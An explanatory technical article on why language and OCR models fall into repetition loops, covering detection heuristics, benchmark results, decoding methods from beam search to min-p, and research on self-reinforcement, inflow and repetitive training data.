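Van Strien reports that a model named OvisOCR2, given a blank page from an 1881 Russian entomology journal, wrote "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" 1,490 times before reaching its limit of 16,384 tokens. Three other models wrote the sentence once and stopped. The page was part of the *BHL OCR Leaderboard*, which tests models on 2,165 pages from six natural history volumes that experts had transcribed by hand. In the November 2026 results, 19 of the 26 models looped on at least one page, and the worst looped on more than 6% of the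 pages. These figures come from what van Strien calls working notes, tested on little beyond the data he reports.

His compression rule checks only the end of the output because a model may transcribe most of a page correctly before it starts to loop. The rule caught 736 of 749 looping pages and wrongly flagged 51 of about 40,000 normal ones. He chose the thresholds using these same pages, so this result is optimistic. On a second collection of books, an encyclopaedia and typescripts, the rule caught 392 of 412 looping pages and wrongly flagged 75 of roughly 7,200 normal ones, a false-positive rate about eight times as high.

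Many of these errors came from pages that really are repetitive. Of 12 false positives that he checked in the second collection, 11 were tables with padding or rows of empty cells. Rows of dots between names and page numbers also caused a 1907 index of birds to be flagged. The transcription was correct, but its last 500 bytes compressed to 114. Code can cause the same problem, since programs often contain many nearly identical lines.

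Another simple check is whether the output reached the token limit, but truncated text isn't always looping. In a collection of historical newspapers, 190 pages reached a limit of 16,384 tokens, and fewer than half of them were loops. The rest contained more text than the limit allowed and needed a higher limit, whereas a looping page needs another attempt or a different model.

In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) combined the two checks, counting an output as degenerate only if it reached the token limit and contained repeated n-grams. This excludes dense pages but misses any loop the model escapes before the limit. They tested models on 496 pages in Brazilian Portuguese, including handwriting and legal documents. Among open models they had not trained further, Qwen3-VL-8B degenerated on 5.65% of pages, GLM-OCR on 11.69% and DeepSeek-OCR on 21.98%.

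Cardoso and colleagues then trained five models in two stages. Supervised fine-tuning taught the models to reproduce reference transcriptions. Direct preference optimization (DPO) used pairs of transcriptions and raised the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. The researchers deliberately kept looping outputs to use as the worse transcription in such pairs.

| Model | Before training | After fine-tuning | After DPO |
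|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-4b-it | 33.96% | 16.13% | 4.03% |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 2.62% | 1.61% | 0.20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.42% | 1.61% | 1.01% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 1.41% | 1.01% | 0.40% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.60% | 3.23% | 1.41% |

DPO reduced the rate for every model, but some of the differences involve very few pages. For Nanonets-OCR2-3B, the fall from 1.61% to 0.20% is a change from eight pages to one. The researchers also work for the company that built the benchmark and the winning models. The fine-tuning method affected the rate too. After a version of the first stage that trains only a small set of added weights, gemma-3-4b-it degenerated on 52.02% of pages.

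A low loop rate doesn't necessarily mean good transcription. Qwen2.5-VL-3B looped least before fine-tuning, yet its transcription score was only 0.549 out of 1. Fine-tuning raised the score to 0.819 while the loop rate rose more than fivefold.

Even rare loops can slow down processing, because a looping page takes up memory and processing time until it reaches the limit, which delays the other pages on the same machine. In some of Cardoso and colleagues' tests, one such page nearly doubled the computing time for a whole set of requests.

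### Loops that string counts miss

These checks can miss a loop that changes slightly on each pass. One OCR output that van Strien found ran "779. S / 780. E / 781. S" and so on, and the changing numbers kept it from compressing enough to trigger his rule. In a similar example from Welleck and colleagues, a model writing about a basketball player kept repeating that he was named to the same team, each time with a new date. That text had a seq-rep-4 of 0.277, compared with 0.787 for a passage that repeated "We're going to crash". The lower score is still well above the human average, but it understates how little the text progresses.

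Semantic loops can go completely undetected. A third invented passage reads: "The ferry was late. The boat came in behind schedule. It did not arrive on time. The vessel was delayed." No word pair occurs twice, so its diversity score is a perfect 1, higher than the normal passage's 0.93.

In real reasoning, too, a model can repeat an idea before it repeats exact words. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* describes a small model working on a competition problem about pairing letters into two-letter words. The model explained repeatedly, in different words, that the letters in each word were in alphabetical order. A string count could detect the problem only later, when the model began repeating one statement exactly. Liquid AI cites *Circular Reasoning* for the same sequence. Some newer detectors therefore use the network's internal states instead of its text.

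## 2018 to 2020: the most probable text and the turn to sampling

Between 2018 and 2020, sampling began to replace search for the most probable output, which researchers had used to generate text for decades. They had assumed that a good model gives better text a higher probability, but experiments showed that this fails for stories, articles and other open-ended text. Chatbots that kept answering "I don't know" had been an early sign of the problem.

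### Beam search

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable text because it never revises an earlier choice. Suppose a model starts a sentence with "The" (probability 0.6) or "A" (0.4). The most probable next word has a probability of 0.3 after "The" and 0.9 after "A". Greedy decoding takes "The" and produces a two-word text with a probability of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, although a text starting with "A" has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

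Beam search reduces this risk by keeping k partial texts at once, where k is the beam width. At each step it extends every partial text with every token in the vocabulary, adds the new token's log-probability to the text's running total, and keeps the k texts with the highest totals. A finished text stays in the beam as long as its total is among the k highest. With a width of 2, beam search keeps both "The" and "A" after the first step and finds the better text at the second.

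A wider beam usually finds more probable text, but that text can be worse. Shaham and Levy (2021), in *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?*, tried widths from 1 to 320 on translation from English to French. The BLEU score rose from 40.3 at width 1 to 40.8 at width 4, then fell to 38.7 at width 80 and 11.8 at width 320. One known cause is that translation models often give their highest probability to an empty translation, an extreme form of the bias toward short replies seen in chatbots. A narrow beam drops the empty translation at the first step, when many other openings are more probable, but a wide beam keeps it until the longer texts become less probable. Holtzman and colleagues found the same effect with GPT-2 Large, which stopped immediately after the unicorn story prompt at beam widths of 64 or more.

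Translation systems can avoid the problem by using a narrow beam, because the source sentence determines most of the output. A story opening constrains the continuation far less, so the text tends to loop even with a narrow beam.

### Top-k and nucleus sampling

Sampling from the full distribution avoids searching for the most probable text but sometimes picks a token that makes no sense. Top-k sampling, which Fan and colleagues applied to story generation in 2018, picks only from the k most probable tokens. OpenAI used it for the GPT-2 samples that drew wide attention in February 2019. Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling, because the number of sensible next words varies widely between contexts.

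Here are two invented distributions over five words, one flat and one peaked:

| "In the drawer she found a …" | Probability | "Once upon a …" | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| key | 0.24 | time | 0.92 |
| letter | 0.22 | midnight | 0.04 |
| coin | 0.20 | hill | 0.02 |
| knife | 0.18 | star | 0.015 |
| map | 0.16 | the | 0.005 |

In the flat case, top-k sampling with k = 3 keeps "key", "letter" and "coin" but discards "knife" and "map", which are just as sensible and have a combined probability of 0.34. Raising k to 5 restores them but also allows the ungrammatical "Once upon a the" in the peaked case.

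Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 adds up the probabilities, starting with the most probable word, until the total reaches 0.9. In the flat case the running total is 0.24, 0.46, 0.66, 0.84 and 1.00, so all five words stay. In the peaked case "time" alone has a probability of 0.92, so it is the only word kept. Both methods then divide the probabilities of the remaining words by their sum, so they add up to one again. With k = 3, for example, the probability of "key" rises from 0.24 to 0.24 / 0.66 = 0.36.

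### The comparison on GPT-2

Holtzman and colleagues compared the methods on GPT-2 Large. They gave the model the first 1 to 40 tokens of web documents from outside its training data and generated 5,000 passages with each method. A passage ended when the model produced its end token or reached 200 tokens. The perplexity column shows how predictable each set of texts was to GPT-2, and the loop column shows how many texts ended in a phrase repeated at least three times. HUSE, for which higher is better, measures how hard it is for a classifier to tell a method's texts from human ones, given the model's probabilities and human ratings of how typical each text seems.

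| Method | Perplexity | Ending in a loop | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.38 | 0.28% | – |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% | – |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% | – |
| Full sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% | 0.79 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% | 0.08 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
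| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.97 |

Greedy decoding and beam search both produced text that was far too predictable, and greedy decoding looped in nearly three out of four passages. Beam search looped less often, but this is a weak advantage, since loops became rarer with wider beams largely because the texts became shorter and left less room for a loop.

Full sampling had the opposite problem. Its text looped no more often than human writing but was much less predictable. One continuation of a news story about stranded whales included an invented species called the "umidauda". Holtzman and colleagues blamed an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each with a tiny probability, whose combined probability is too high. If bad tokens have a combined probability of 1% at each step, the chance of avoiding them for 200 steps is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

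Lowering the temperature makes the tail less probable but also brings sampling closer to greedy decoding. Combining top-k sampling with a temperature of 0.7, as was common at the time, raised the loop rate from 0.78% to 8.86%.

Nucleus sampling had the perplexity closest to that of human text and the highest HUSE score, but its lead over top-k sampling with k = 640 was small, and it looped slightly more often (18 passages against 14). Truncation gives most tokens a probability of zero, which at first brought both methods' HUSE scores close to 0, so Holtzman and colleagues mixed in 10% of the full distribution when they generated text for this test. The experiment is much stronger evidence against maximizing probability than for one way of truncating over another.

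### Why people don't write the most probable text

Beam search already produced text with a higher probability per token than human writing, so its failures didn't come from missing even more probable text. A more thorough search would move further away from what people write. Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that this difference is a property of human language itself. They cited the philosopher Paul Grice, whose maxims of conversation imply that people avoid stating the obvious. On this view, nobody would bother to write a text made up of the most expected word at every point. They inferred that larger models trained with the same objective were unlikely to solve the problem.

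*Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that weakens part of this argument. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, but its probability is only about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Any particular sequence with 60 heads is even less probable, but there are so many of them that the chance of getting exactly 60 heads is about 8%. A typical sequence of flips therefore differs from the most probable one, so the same difference in human text doesn't, by itself, require an explanation based on how people communicate.

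The coin example also shows that the two failures in the GPT-2 experiment have different causes. Full sampling from a perfect model would produce text statistically the same as human text, with the same perplexity. GPT-2's sampled text had a perplexity of 22.73, compared with 12.38 for human text, so the model's probabilities must have been wrong. But greedy decoding would produce atypical text even if every probability were right.

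Meister and colleagues then make a claim closer to Grice, that people avoid words that carry too little information, which would be dull, and words that carry too much, which would be hard to follow. The information content of a word is −log p, so an unexpected word carries more information than an expected one. If the claim is right, each word should carry about the average amount for its context, which is the entropy H of the next-word distribution. In human text from three tasks, the differences between −log p and H did cluster around zero. But these differences average zero for any text whose words follow the model's probabilities, whatever the writer's aims, so only the narrowness of the cluster can support the claim.

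Their decoding method, typical sampling, ranks tokens by |−log p − H| and keeps the closest ones until their probabilities add up to a chosen τ. With natural logarithms, the flat drawer distribution has an entropy of 1.60:

| Word | −log p | Distance from H |
|---|---|---|
| coin | 1.61 | 0.01 |
| letter | 1.51 | 0.09 |
| knife | 1.71 | 0.12 |
| key | 1.43 | 0.17 |
| map | 1.83 | 0.23 |

At τ = 0.5, typical sampling keeps "coin", "letter" and "knife" but discards the most probable word, "key", which nucleus sampling never does. In the peaked case, the entropy H is 0.37, "time" has by far the closest surprisal to H, and both methods keep only "time".

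Typical sampling showed little advantage in the experiments. Meister and colleagues had crowdworkers rate stories from 1 to 5, using a GPT-2 Large model they had fine-tuned on fiction. Typical sampling scored 4.13 or 4.15 depending on τ, nucleus sampling at 0.95 scored 4.13, and the human stories scored 4.12, each with a standard error of 0.02. Full sampling also scored 4.13, so the methods' ratings hardly differed. Typical sampling did repeat words at close to the human rate over a wider range of settings than the other methods, which makes it easier to tune. For news summaries, where the article limits what the model can write, beam search had the highest rating.

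### The likelihood trap

*Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) directly measured how the quality of text varies with its probability. Crowdworkers rated 100 continuations from GPT-2 Large that ranged from very improbable to very probable. Ratings rose with log-probability up to −58.09 and then fell, a pattern the researchers named the likelihood trap. For a 30-token continuation, the length used in their main experiments, the turning point corresponds to an average probability of about 0.14 per token.

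One prompt was about the Atlanta Falcons' start to the 2015 American football season. A reasonable continuation had a log-probability of −74. Another, with a log-probability of −14 and so about 10²⁶ times as probable, finished the sentence and then copied the opening of the prompt. For a different prompt, a continuation with a log-probability of −229 turned into strings of random letters.

Ordinary sampling rarely falls into this trap, since less than 0.5% of the sampled continuations were above the turning point. Zhang and colleagues tried a method that rejected everything above that point and otherwise favoured continuations with a high total probability, but it did worse than every other method they tested. One reason may be that the turning point varies between prompts. A second experiment suggests that total probability alone also can't measure quality. Raters clearly preferred continuations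 sampled at temperature 0.7 to continuations from full sampling with the same total probability. A text can reach a given total with fairly probable words throughout, or with one absurd word among many obvious ones. This fits Meister and colleagues' later argument that each word matters separately, though it doesn't show that human communication is the reason.

The likelihood trap confirms the pattern that Holtzman and colleagues described, but Zhang and colleagues did not investigate its causes, so their work doesn't test Holtzman and colleagues' explanation. The prediction about larger models has held up only partly. Later models loop less under greedy decoding, although many of them also had training beyond next-word prediction. Grice's maxims may explain why people avoid repetition, but they don't explain why a model that learned from people's writing gives a phrase a higher probability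 each time it recurs.

Zhang and colleagues also compared decoding methods at equal levels of diversity, using more than 38,000 paired ratings. Matching diversity matters because a low-diversity setting of one method can easily beat a high-diversity setting of another. The methods were about equally good at high diversity, but at low diversity nucleus sampling did best, followed by top-k sampling and then temperature alone.

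### Text that never ends

Truncation can keep text from ever ending, even when full sampling would end it. Suppose that at every step a model gives the token "a" a probability of 0.5, "b" 0.4 and the end token 0.1. With full sampling, the chance that the text is still going after 100 steps is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%, and the chance that it never ends is zero. Top-k sampling with k = 2 always excludes the end token, so the text never ends. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.8 also keeps only "a" and "b", so it has the same result.

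In *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) proved that a decoding method can produce endless text from a neural language model even when the model gives such text a total probability of zero. They constructed a network that always ranks the end token last but keeps its probability above a fixed minimum. Because of this minimum, endless text has zero probability under the model, but any method that excludes the lowest-ranked token can never select the end token.

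The proof shows only that such a network exists, so the researchers also measured how often trained networks failed to stop. They trained two kinds of recurrent network on sentences from Wikipedia and set a limit of 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training example. Greedy decoding reached the limit for 12.35% of prompts with the simpler network and 1.53% with the other. Nucleus sampling reached it for at most 0.13%, even with p as low as 0.2, so endless text should be very rare at the usual values of 0.9 or more. With a small GPT-2 model trained further on Wikipedia, greedy decoding left 37.91% of texts unfinished after 500 tokens.

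Welleck and colleagues proposed two remedies. One is to keep the end token among the candidates at every step, whatever its rank. The other changes the model so that the probability of ending can only rise:

p(end at step t) ≥ 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ

With ε = 0.0025, the value used for GPT-2, this probability passes one half after about 277 steps, and greedy decoding must then stop. The change cut the share of unfinished texts from 37.91% to zero but raised the model's perplexity on human text from 20.92 to 27.25, a substantial loss of accuracy. Neither remedy prevents loops, because a model can still repeat a phrase until the text ends.

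### Why cutting off the tail works

Nucleus sampling was in wide use before anyone had a mathematical account of why truncation helps. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, offered one. Let p\*(i) be the true probability of token i and p(i) the model's estimate. Assume that the model never underestimates a token by more than a fixed factor:

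p(j) ≥ e^(−δ) p\*(j) for every token j

The model's probabilities add up to one, so whatever it gives to token i is missing from the others:

p(i) = 1 − Σ p(j) ≤ 1 − e^(−δ) Σ p\*(j) = 1 − e^(−δ) (1 − p\*(i))

Both sums run over all tokens except i. If token i can never occur in this context, p\*(i) is zero and the model assigns it a probability of at most 1 − e^(−δ). Any token to which the model assigns a higher probability must therefore be a possible continuation.

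For instance, if the model always gives a token at least 95% of its true probability, the threshold is 0.05. That threshold would keep all five words in the drawer example. After "Once upon a", it would keep only "time" and discard "midnight", a good continuation with a probability of 0.04. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that any threshold loses some good tokens.

The guarantee depends on δ, which nobody knows for a real model. If a model can underestimate a token's probability by half, the threshold rises to 0.5 and rejects every word in the drawer example. Top-k and nucleus sampling can be seen as rough guesses at the right threshold in each context. The theory explains how truncation prevents gibberish, but not how it affects loops. A stricter threshold brings decoding closer to greedy, which makes loops more likely.

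One source of the errors is the "softmax bottleneck". A model computes its logits from a list of numbers, about 700 to 1,200 in the smaller GPT-2 models, while the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. It therefore can't produce every distribution, and raising one token's probability may unavoidably raise another's. Finlayson and colleagues designed a sampler that uses this constraint to reject some probable tokens and keep some improbable ones. In one comparison judged by people, it won 43% of the time and lost 38%. In another, with a stricter setting, it won 48% and lost 47%. The sampler also added about a tenth of a second per token.

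### Min-p sampling and the settings in use

Nguyen and colleagues introduced min-p sampling in 2024. It keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the most probable token's. With a fraction of 0.1, the cut-off in the drawer example is 0.024, which keeps all five words. After "Once upon a", the cut-off is 0.092, which keeps only "time". Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p gave better and more varied text than other samplers, especially at high temperatures. Their paper was among the highest-scoring submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

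Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the evidence and found that it didn't support these claims. The original human study had left out the scores for plain temperature sampling, a third of the data. Schaeffer and colleagues restored them and compared min-p with two other samplers on quality and diversity at three temperatures, making 12 comparisons in all. Min-p was significantly better in five at the usual 5% level. But 12 independent tests have a 46% chance of producing at least one false positive even if no real difference exists. After correction for this, only min-p's higher quality than plain sampling at temperature 3 remained significant. In a second human study by Nguyen and colleagues, min-p did better only under conditions where every sampler scored lower than it could with other settings.

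Min-p had also benefited from more tuning in a test where another language model judged the text. The test tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for nucleus sampling and ten times as many as for plain sampling, and the best of many attempts tends to look good partly by luck. Schaeffer and colleagues ran their own test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with temperatures from 0 to 3. When each sampler had the same number of attempts, min-p was generally no better than the others, though with one prompt format it scored higher for 2 of 12 models. These results do not show that min-p is worse than nucleus sampling, and the reanalysis did not measure loops.

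Some newer work considers whole sets of outputs rather than single tokens. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) selects from a pool of candidates with a determinantal point process, a probability model that favours sets whose members differ. The paper reports more varied answers on GSM8K, with about the same chance that at least one is correct. This addresses sameness across outputs, but a varied set can still include a text that loops.

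Developers often combine the older methods. In its 2025 documentation for Qwen3, Alibaba recommended a temperature of 0.6 with p = 0.95 and k = 20 for the model's reasoning mode, and warned that greedy decoding could cause endless repetition. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it fixed temperature and p at 1 so users could not change them. Recommended settings reduce the risk of loops but do not eliminate it, as Chen and Wang found with structured text.

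## 2019 to 2023: why one repetition makes the next more likely

Sampling makes loops rarer but doesn't explain why a phrase that has just appeared is so likely to appear again. Holtzman and colleagues noticed that each repetition of a phrase raised the probability of the next one. They called this a positive feedback loop but did not investigate its cause. It happened with the vast majority of phrases they tested, whether short or long, and even with phrases sampled at random rather than taken from human text.

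### Measuring self-reinforcement

Xu and colleagues named the effect self-reinforcement and measured it. They trained a model with 750 million parameters on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words. They took 1,000 sentences from each of three sources: Wikipedia articles outside the training data, books, and strings of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. They repeated each sentence 100 times, fed the result to the model, and recorded the probability it assigned to each token.

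Because the researchers supplied the text, the results describe the model's probabilities independently of any decoding method. The researchers compared each token's probability with that of the same token in the first copy. For example, they would compare the probability of "oranges" after "I love oranges. I love", where the context already contains "oranges" following "I love", with its probability after "I love" alone.

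Let L be the number of tokens in the sentence and pₙ(l) the probability of its l-th token in copy n, where n = 0 is the first copy. The three measures are:

- Average token probability: TPₙ = (1/L) Σ pₙ(l)
- Rate of increased probability: IPₙ = the share of tokens for which pₙ(l) > p₀(l)
- Winner rate: WRₙ = the share of tokens for which pₙ(l) > p₀(l) and which are also the model's top choice

Here is an invented example:

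| Token | First copy | Second copy | Top choice in second copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | 0.15 | No |
| ferry | 0.01 | 0.40 | Yes |
| was | 0.30 | 0.70 | Yes |
| late | 0.05 | 0.35 | No |

The average token probability rises from 0.14 to 0.40. Three of the four tokens gained probability, so IP₁ is 0.75. Two of those three are also top choices, so the winner rate, WR₁, is 0.5. Greedy decoding would not yet repeat the full sentence, but it would if the winner rate reached 1.

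In the experiment, more than 90% of token probabilities rose after a single repeat, even for the random strings. All three measures kept rising with further repeats and then levelled off. Xu and colleagues also found the effect in text the model wrote itself. As the model repeated the crater sentence, the probability of "located" increased almost every time.

Repetition raised a sentence's probability faster when the sentence was more probable to begin with. Wikipedia and book sentences reached high probabilities after a few repeats, while the probability of random strings rose less. The researchers also divided the Wikipedia sentences into five equal groups by initial probability, and the groups that started higher ended higher. This is better evidence than the comparison with random strings, because all five groups contain real sentences from one source. The pattern also explains why greedy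 decoding is so vulnerable to loops, since it produces sentences that are already probable under the model, which repetition strengthens most.

Xu and colleagues suggested that the model repeats itself because it has learned a shortcut of copying whatever followed the same words earlier. It can't have learned to repeat by imitating loops, since only 0.02% of consecutive sentences in Wikitext-103 are repeats. Xu and colleagues did not explain why training produces the shortcut.

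### How little has to repeat

In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on Meta's OPT and LLaMA model families, using models with 125 million to 65 billion parameters. When they repeated "Answer is A", LLaMA-7B's probability for "A" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. The probability of repeated random strings also approached 1, which it had not done in the earlier experiment. Yan and colleagues suggested that model size and the amount of training data might explain the difference. Size alone probably doesn't explain it, because even the smallest OPT model showed strong self-reinforcement, and it had only a sixth as many parameters as the model in the earlier experiment.

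They then tested how much of a sentence has to stay the same. They kept a few tokens of a random string fixed, replaced the others with new random tokens in each copy, and repeated the pattern 20 times. A readable equivalent would be "Apple there is red", "Apple logo is red" and "Apple juice is red". Even with only two tokens fixed, the first made the second more probable as the copies accumulated. When the two were adjacent, the second token's probability rose from about 0 to 0.4 within several copies. When other tokens separated them, it rose to about 0.2, regardless of the distance. The effect therefore doesn't require an exact repeat, which helps explain loops in which a date or number changes on each pass.

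Self-reinforcement is also useful. People often put several worked examples in a prompt so that the model answers a new question in the same format. Yan and colleagues found that the model learns from the repeated labels in these examples to answer with a letter from A to D, even if random tokens replace the example questions and answer options. But the same effect can bias the answer. When all five examples had the answer D, LLaMA-65B's accuracy rose from 52% to 77% on questions whose answer was D, and fell from 63% to 58% on the others.

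### The chance of escaping a loop

Suppose a model is repeating a 10-token phrase and gives each next token of the phrase a probability of q. With full sampling, the chance of completing another cycle is:

c = q¹⁰

The chance of completing at least two more cycles is c², at least three is c³, and so on. Adding these up gives the expected number of further cycles:

c + c² + c³ + … = c / (1 − c)

| Probability per token, q | Chance of another cycle, c | Expected further cycles |
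|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 9.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 99 |

Early in a loop, sampling is much more likely than greedy decoding to escape. When q is 0.6, the repeated token is always the top choice, so greedy decoding always completes another cycle, while sampling does so less than 1% of the time. By the time q reaches 0.999, sampling has only a 1% chance of leaving the loop in each cycle, and the model writes another 990 repeated tokens on average.

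Common sampling settings make a late escape even harder. Once every token in the loop has a probability of at least 0.95, nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 removes every alternative, so generation can't leave the loop. A low temperature makes the loop more likely to continue. If q is 0.9 and a single alternative has the remaining 0.1, a temperature of 0.6 raises q to about 0.975, and the expected number of further cycles rises from 0.5 to 3.5.

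These calculations keep q constant, but self-reinforcement raises it with each copy. If q is 0.6, 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 over four successive cycles, the chance of completing all four is about 0.2%. Once the first cycle is complete, the chance of completing the other three is 31%. Almost all potential loops therefore fail in the first cycle. This may be one reason Chen and Wang found more loops in tables and logs than in prose, since structured text repeats itself from the start.

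The arithmetic also counts any different token as an escape, although the earlier copies stay in the context and can lead the model to start repeating again. Its main prediction still fits the measurements in *Penalty Decoding* (2023), which tracked self-reinforcement while a model generated text freely. The effect was pronounced under greedy decoding, and sampling was effective at reducing it.

### High-inflow words

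Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, had already proposed a cause in language itself. They argued that too many words lead to the same next word, so a text easily returns to that word and repeats what followed it. They defined a word's inflow as the sum of its probabilities after every possible previous word:

inflow(w) = Σᵥ p(w | v)

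Suppose "the" has a probability of 0.4 after "of", 0.5 after "in" and 0.3 after "on". These three probabilities alone add up to an inflow of 1.2. "York" may be common in a newspaper and still have a low inflow, because it follows almost nothing except "New". If its probability after "New" is 0.5, its inflow is only slightly above 0.5.

For the mathematics, Fu and colleagues used a Markov model, in which the next word depends only on the last one. Let B be the table of next-word probabilities, leaving out the end token, and let m be the average number of words that can follow a given word. They defined the average repetition probability as:

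R = Σₖ tr(B²ᵏ) / mᵏ

The sum runs over loop lengths k from 1 upwards. The trace, tr(B²ᵏ), adds up every word's chance of returning to itself after 2k steps, enough to go round a loop of length k twice. There are about mᵏ paths of k steps from each word, and dividing the trace by this number accounts for the small chance of following the same path both times.

If each of 1,000 words is equally likely to follow any word, R is 1/999, or about 0.001. Under greedy decoding each word has one successor, so m is 1 and any cycle makes R infinite. Because R can exceed 1, it is an index of repetition and not a probability, despite its name.

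Fu and colleagues proved an upper limit on R that rises with inflow. A higher limit allows more repetition but doesn't prove that more will occur. They tested the idea by merging high-inflow pairs such as "involved in" into single words before training. When every method was tuned to produce text about as predictable as human writing, the share of duplicate n-grams was 0.195 with nucleus sampling and 0.156 with merged pairs. Human judges rated the merged version slightly higher overall (3.80 against 3.65) but nearly the same for repetition (3.40 against 3.38). One sample from the merged version still stated four times, with different months, that a battalion had been involved in Operation Iraqi Freedom in 1971.

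Xu and colleagues objected that language models use much more than the last word. A Markov model that uses only the last word can return to a phrase, but it can't show self-reinforcement, because the probability of "oranges" after "love" is the same whether the text has repeated the sentence once or 50 times.

Fu and colleagues had extended their theory to other models by treating longer context as a small random disturbance that averages to zero. This doesn't answer the objection, because self-reinforcement consistently raises the probabilities of repeated tokens.

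A more recent test also counts against inflow. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, decoded greedily from 96 random pairs of tokens, giving the model only the last two tokens at each step, and recorded where each run ended. The most common endpoint was a high-inflow token in 12 of the 13 models he could compare. But compared with 50 tokens of similar frequency, the endpoint had higher inflow in only one model. The runs seem to end on common tokens, whose inflow is high mainly because they are common.

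### The training objective

Other researchers blamed the likelihood objective, the standard training goal of making each next token in human text as probable as possible. Welleck and colleagues argued that it puts too much weight on single tokens relative to whole sequences. A related concern is the mismatch between training and use that Raschka described, usually called exposure bias. If exposure bias were the main cause, errors should build up as the text gets longer.

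*Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) found that this mismatch reduced quality only by a limited amount, which did not grow with the length of the preceding text. Models could even continue well from flawed text. Xu and colleagues replied that these continuations were sampled from the model's full distribution. Sampling can produce a token that breaks the repeated pattern, which removes the matching context and lets the model recover. Greedy decoding does not sample, so the model cannot recover this way. The two results are compatible, because a model that writes normally after leaving a loop may still be unable to leave one under greedy decoding.

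### Repetition in the training data

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, traced loops to ordinary repetition in human writing. They sorted the texts in each of five datasets by the share of repeated word pairs, divided each dataset into six parts with equal word counts, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text and amplified the repetition more than tenfold. This correlation doesn't show that repetition alone caused the effect, because repetitive texts may also differ in subject or style. Models trained on datasets with the same repetition rate also produced different amounts of repetition.

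Their second experiment, repetition dropout, is more informative because it keeps the training text the same. Language models use attention to draw on earlier tokens when predicting the next one. During training, Li and colleagues blocked attention to repeated n-grams with a probability of 0.6, so the model often had to predict the next token without them. For comparison, they trained another model in which they blocked attention to an equal number of random tokens. All the models could use their full context when generating. The first three columns below show the percentage of duplicate 4-grams under greedy decoding, and the last shows perplexity on human text.

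| Training | Wikitext-103 | Legal texts | Web pages | Perplexity, Wikitext-103 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.64% | 42.22% | 67.91% | 21.98 |
| Random tokens blocked | 22.66% | 27.78% | 52.30% | 23.50 |
| Repeated n-grams blocked | 2.14% | 3.49% | 11.10% | 28.26 |
| Human text | 0.28% | 0.50% | 0.61% | – |

The comparison with random tokens shows that the drop comes mainly from blocking repetition, not just from giving the model less context. Repetition dropout also weakens the case against the likelihood objective, because it uses the same objective and removes most of the repetition. The models still had to predict repeated words during training, but they got less practice using earlier occurrences as clues. The experiment shows that loops depend on learning to use those clues, but it doesn't separate the influence of the data from that of the network's copying mechanisms, such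 as induction heads.

The rise in perplexity shows that these clues help predict human text. Li and colleagues examined 300 repeated word pairs from Wikitext-103. About half served a grammatical purpose, about a quarter related to the text's subject, and the rest were fixed expressions such as "pair of". Hiding the earlier occurrence noticeably lowered the probability a standard model gave to the subject-related pairs, but not to the others. In an article about generals' uniforms, for instance, an earlier "generals wore" makes the next one easier to predict.

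Yan and colleagues found a similar pattern in 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The more often a word had appeared in a passage, the more likely it was to appear again. Common words such as "the" may account for part of this, since they are likely to have appeared many times already and to come next anyway. But people also repeat names and topic words when they write. A model that learns this pattern can extend it to whole sentences, which people almost never repeat.

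Li and colleagues claimed that their explanation also covers the earlier ones, and retested two earlier remedies on Wikitext-103: merging high-inflow pairs, and a training method that penalizes words already in the context. They applied each remedy in full, then only to repeated words, then to an equal number of words chosen at random. The table shows the percentage of duplicate 4-grams, compared with 32.64% for standard training.

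| Remedy | Applied in full | Repeated words only | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging high-inflow pairs | 28.35% | 27.12% | 37.56% |
| Penalizing earlier words | 4.44% | 6.94% | 10.94% |

The first row is strong evidence against inflow as a separate cause. Merging only the repeated pairs affected 8.1% of the training words instead of 31.1% and worked slightly better, while merging random high-inflow pairs made repetition worse. The second row supports the data explanation less strongly, because penalizing a random selection of earlier words still removed two-thirds of the repetition.

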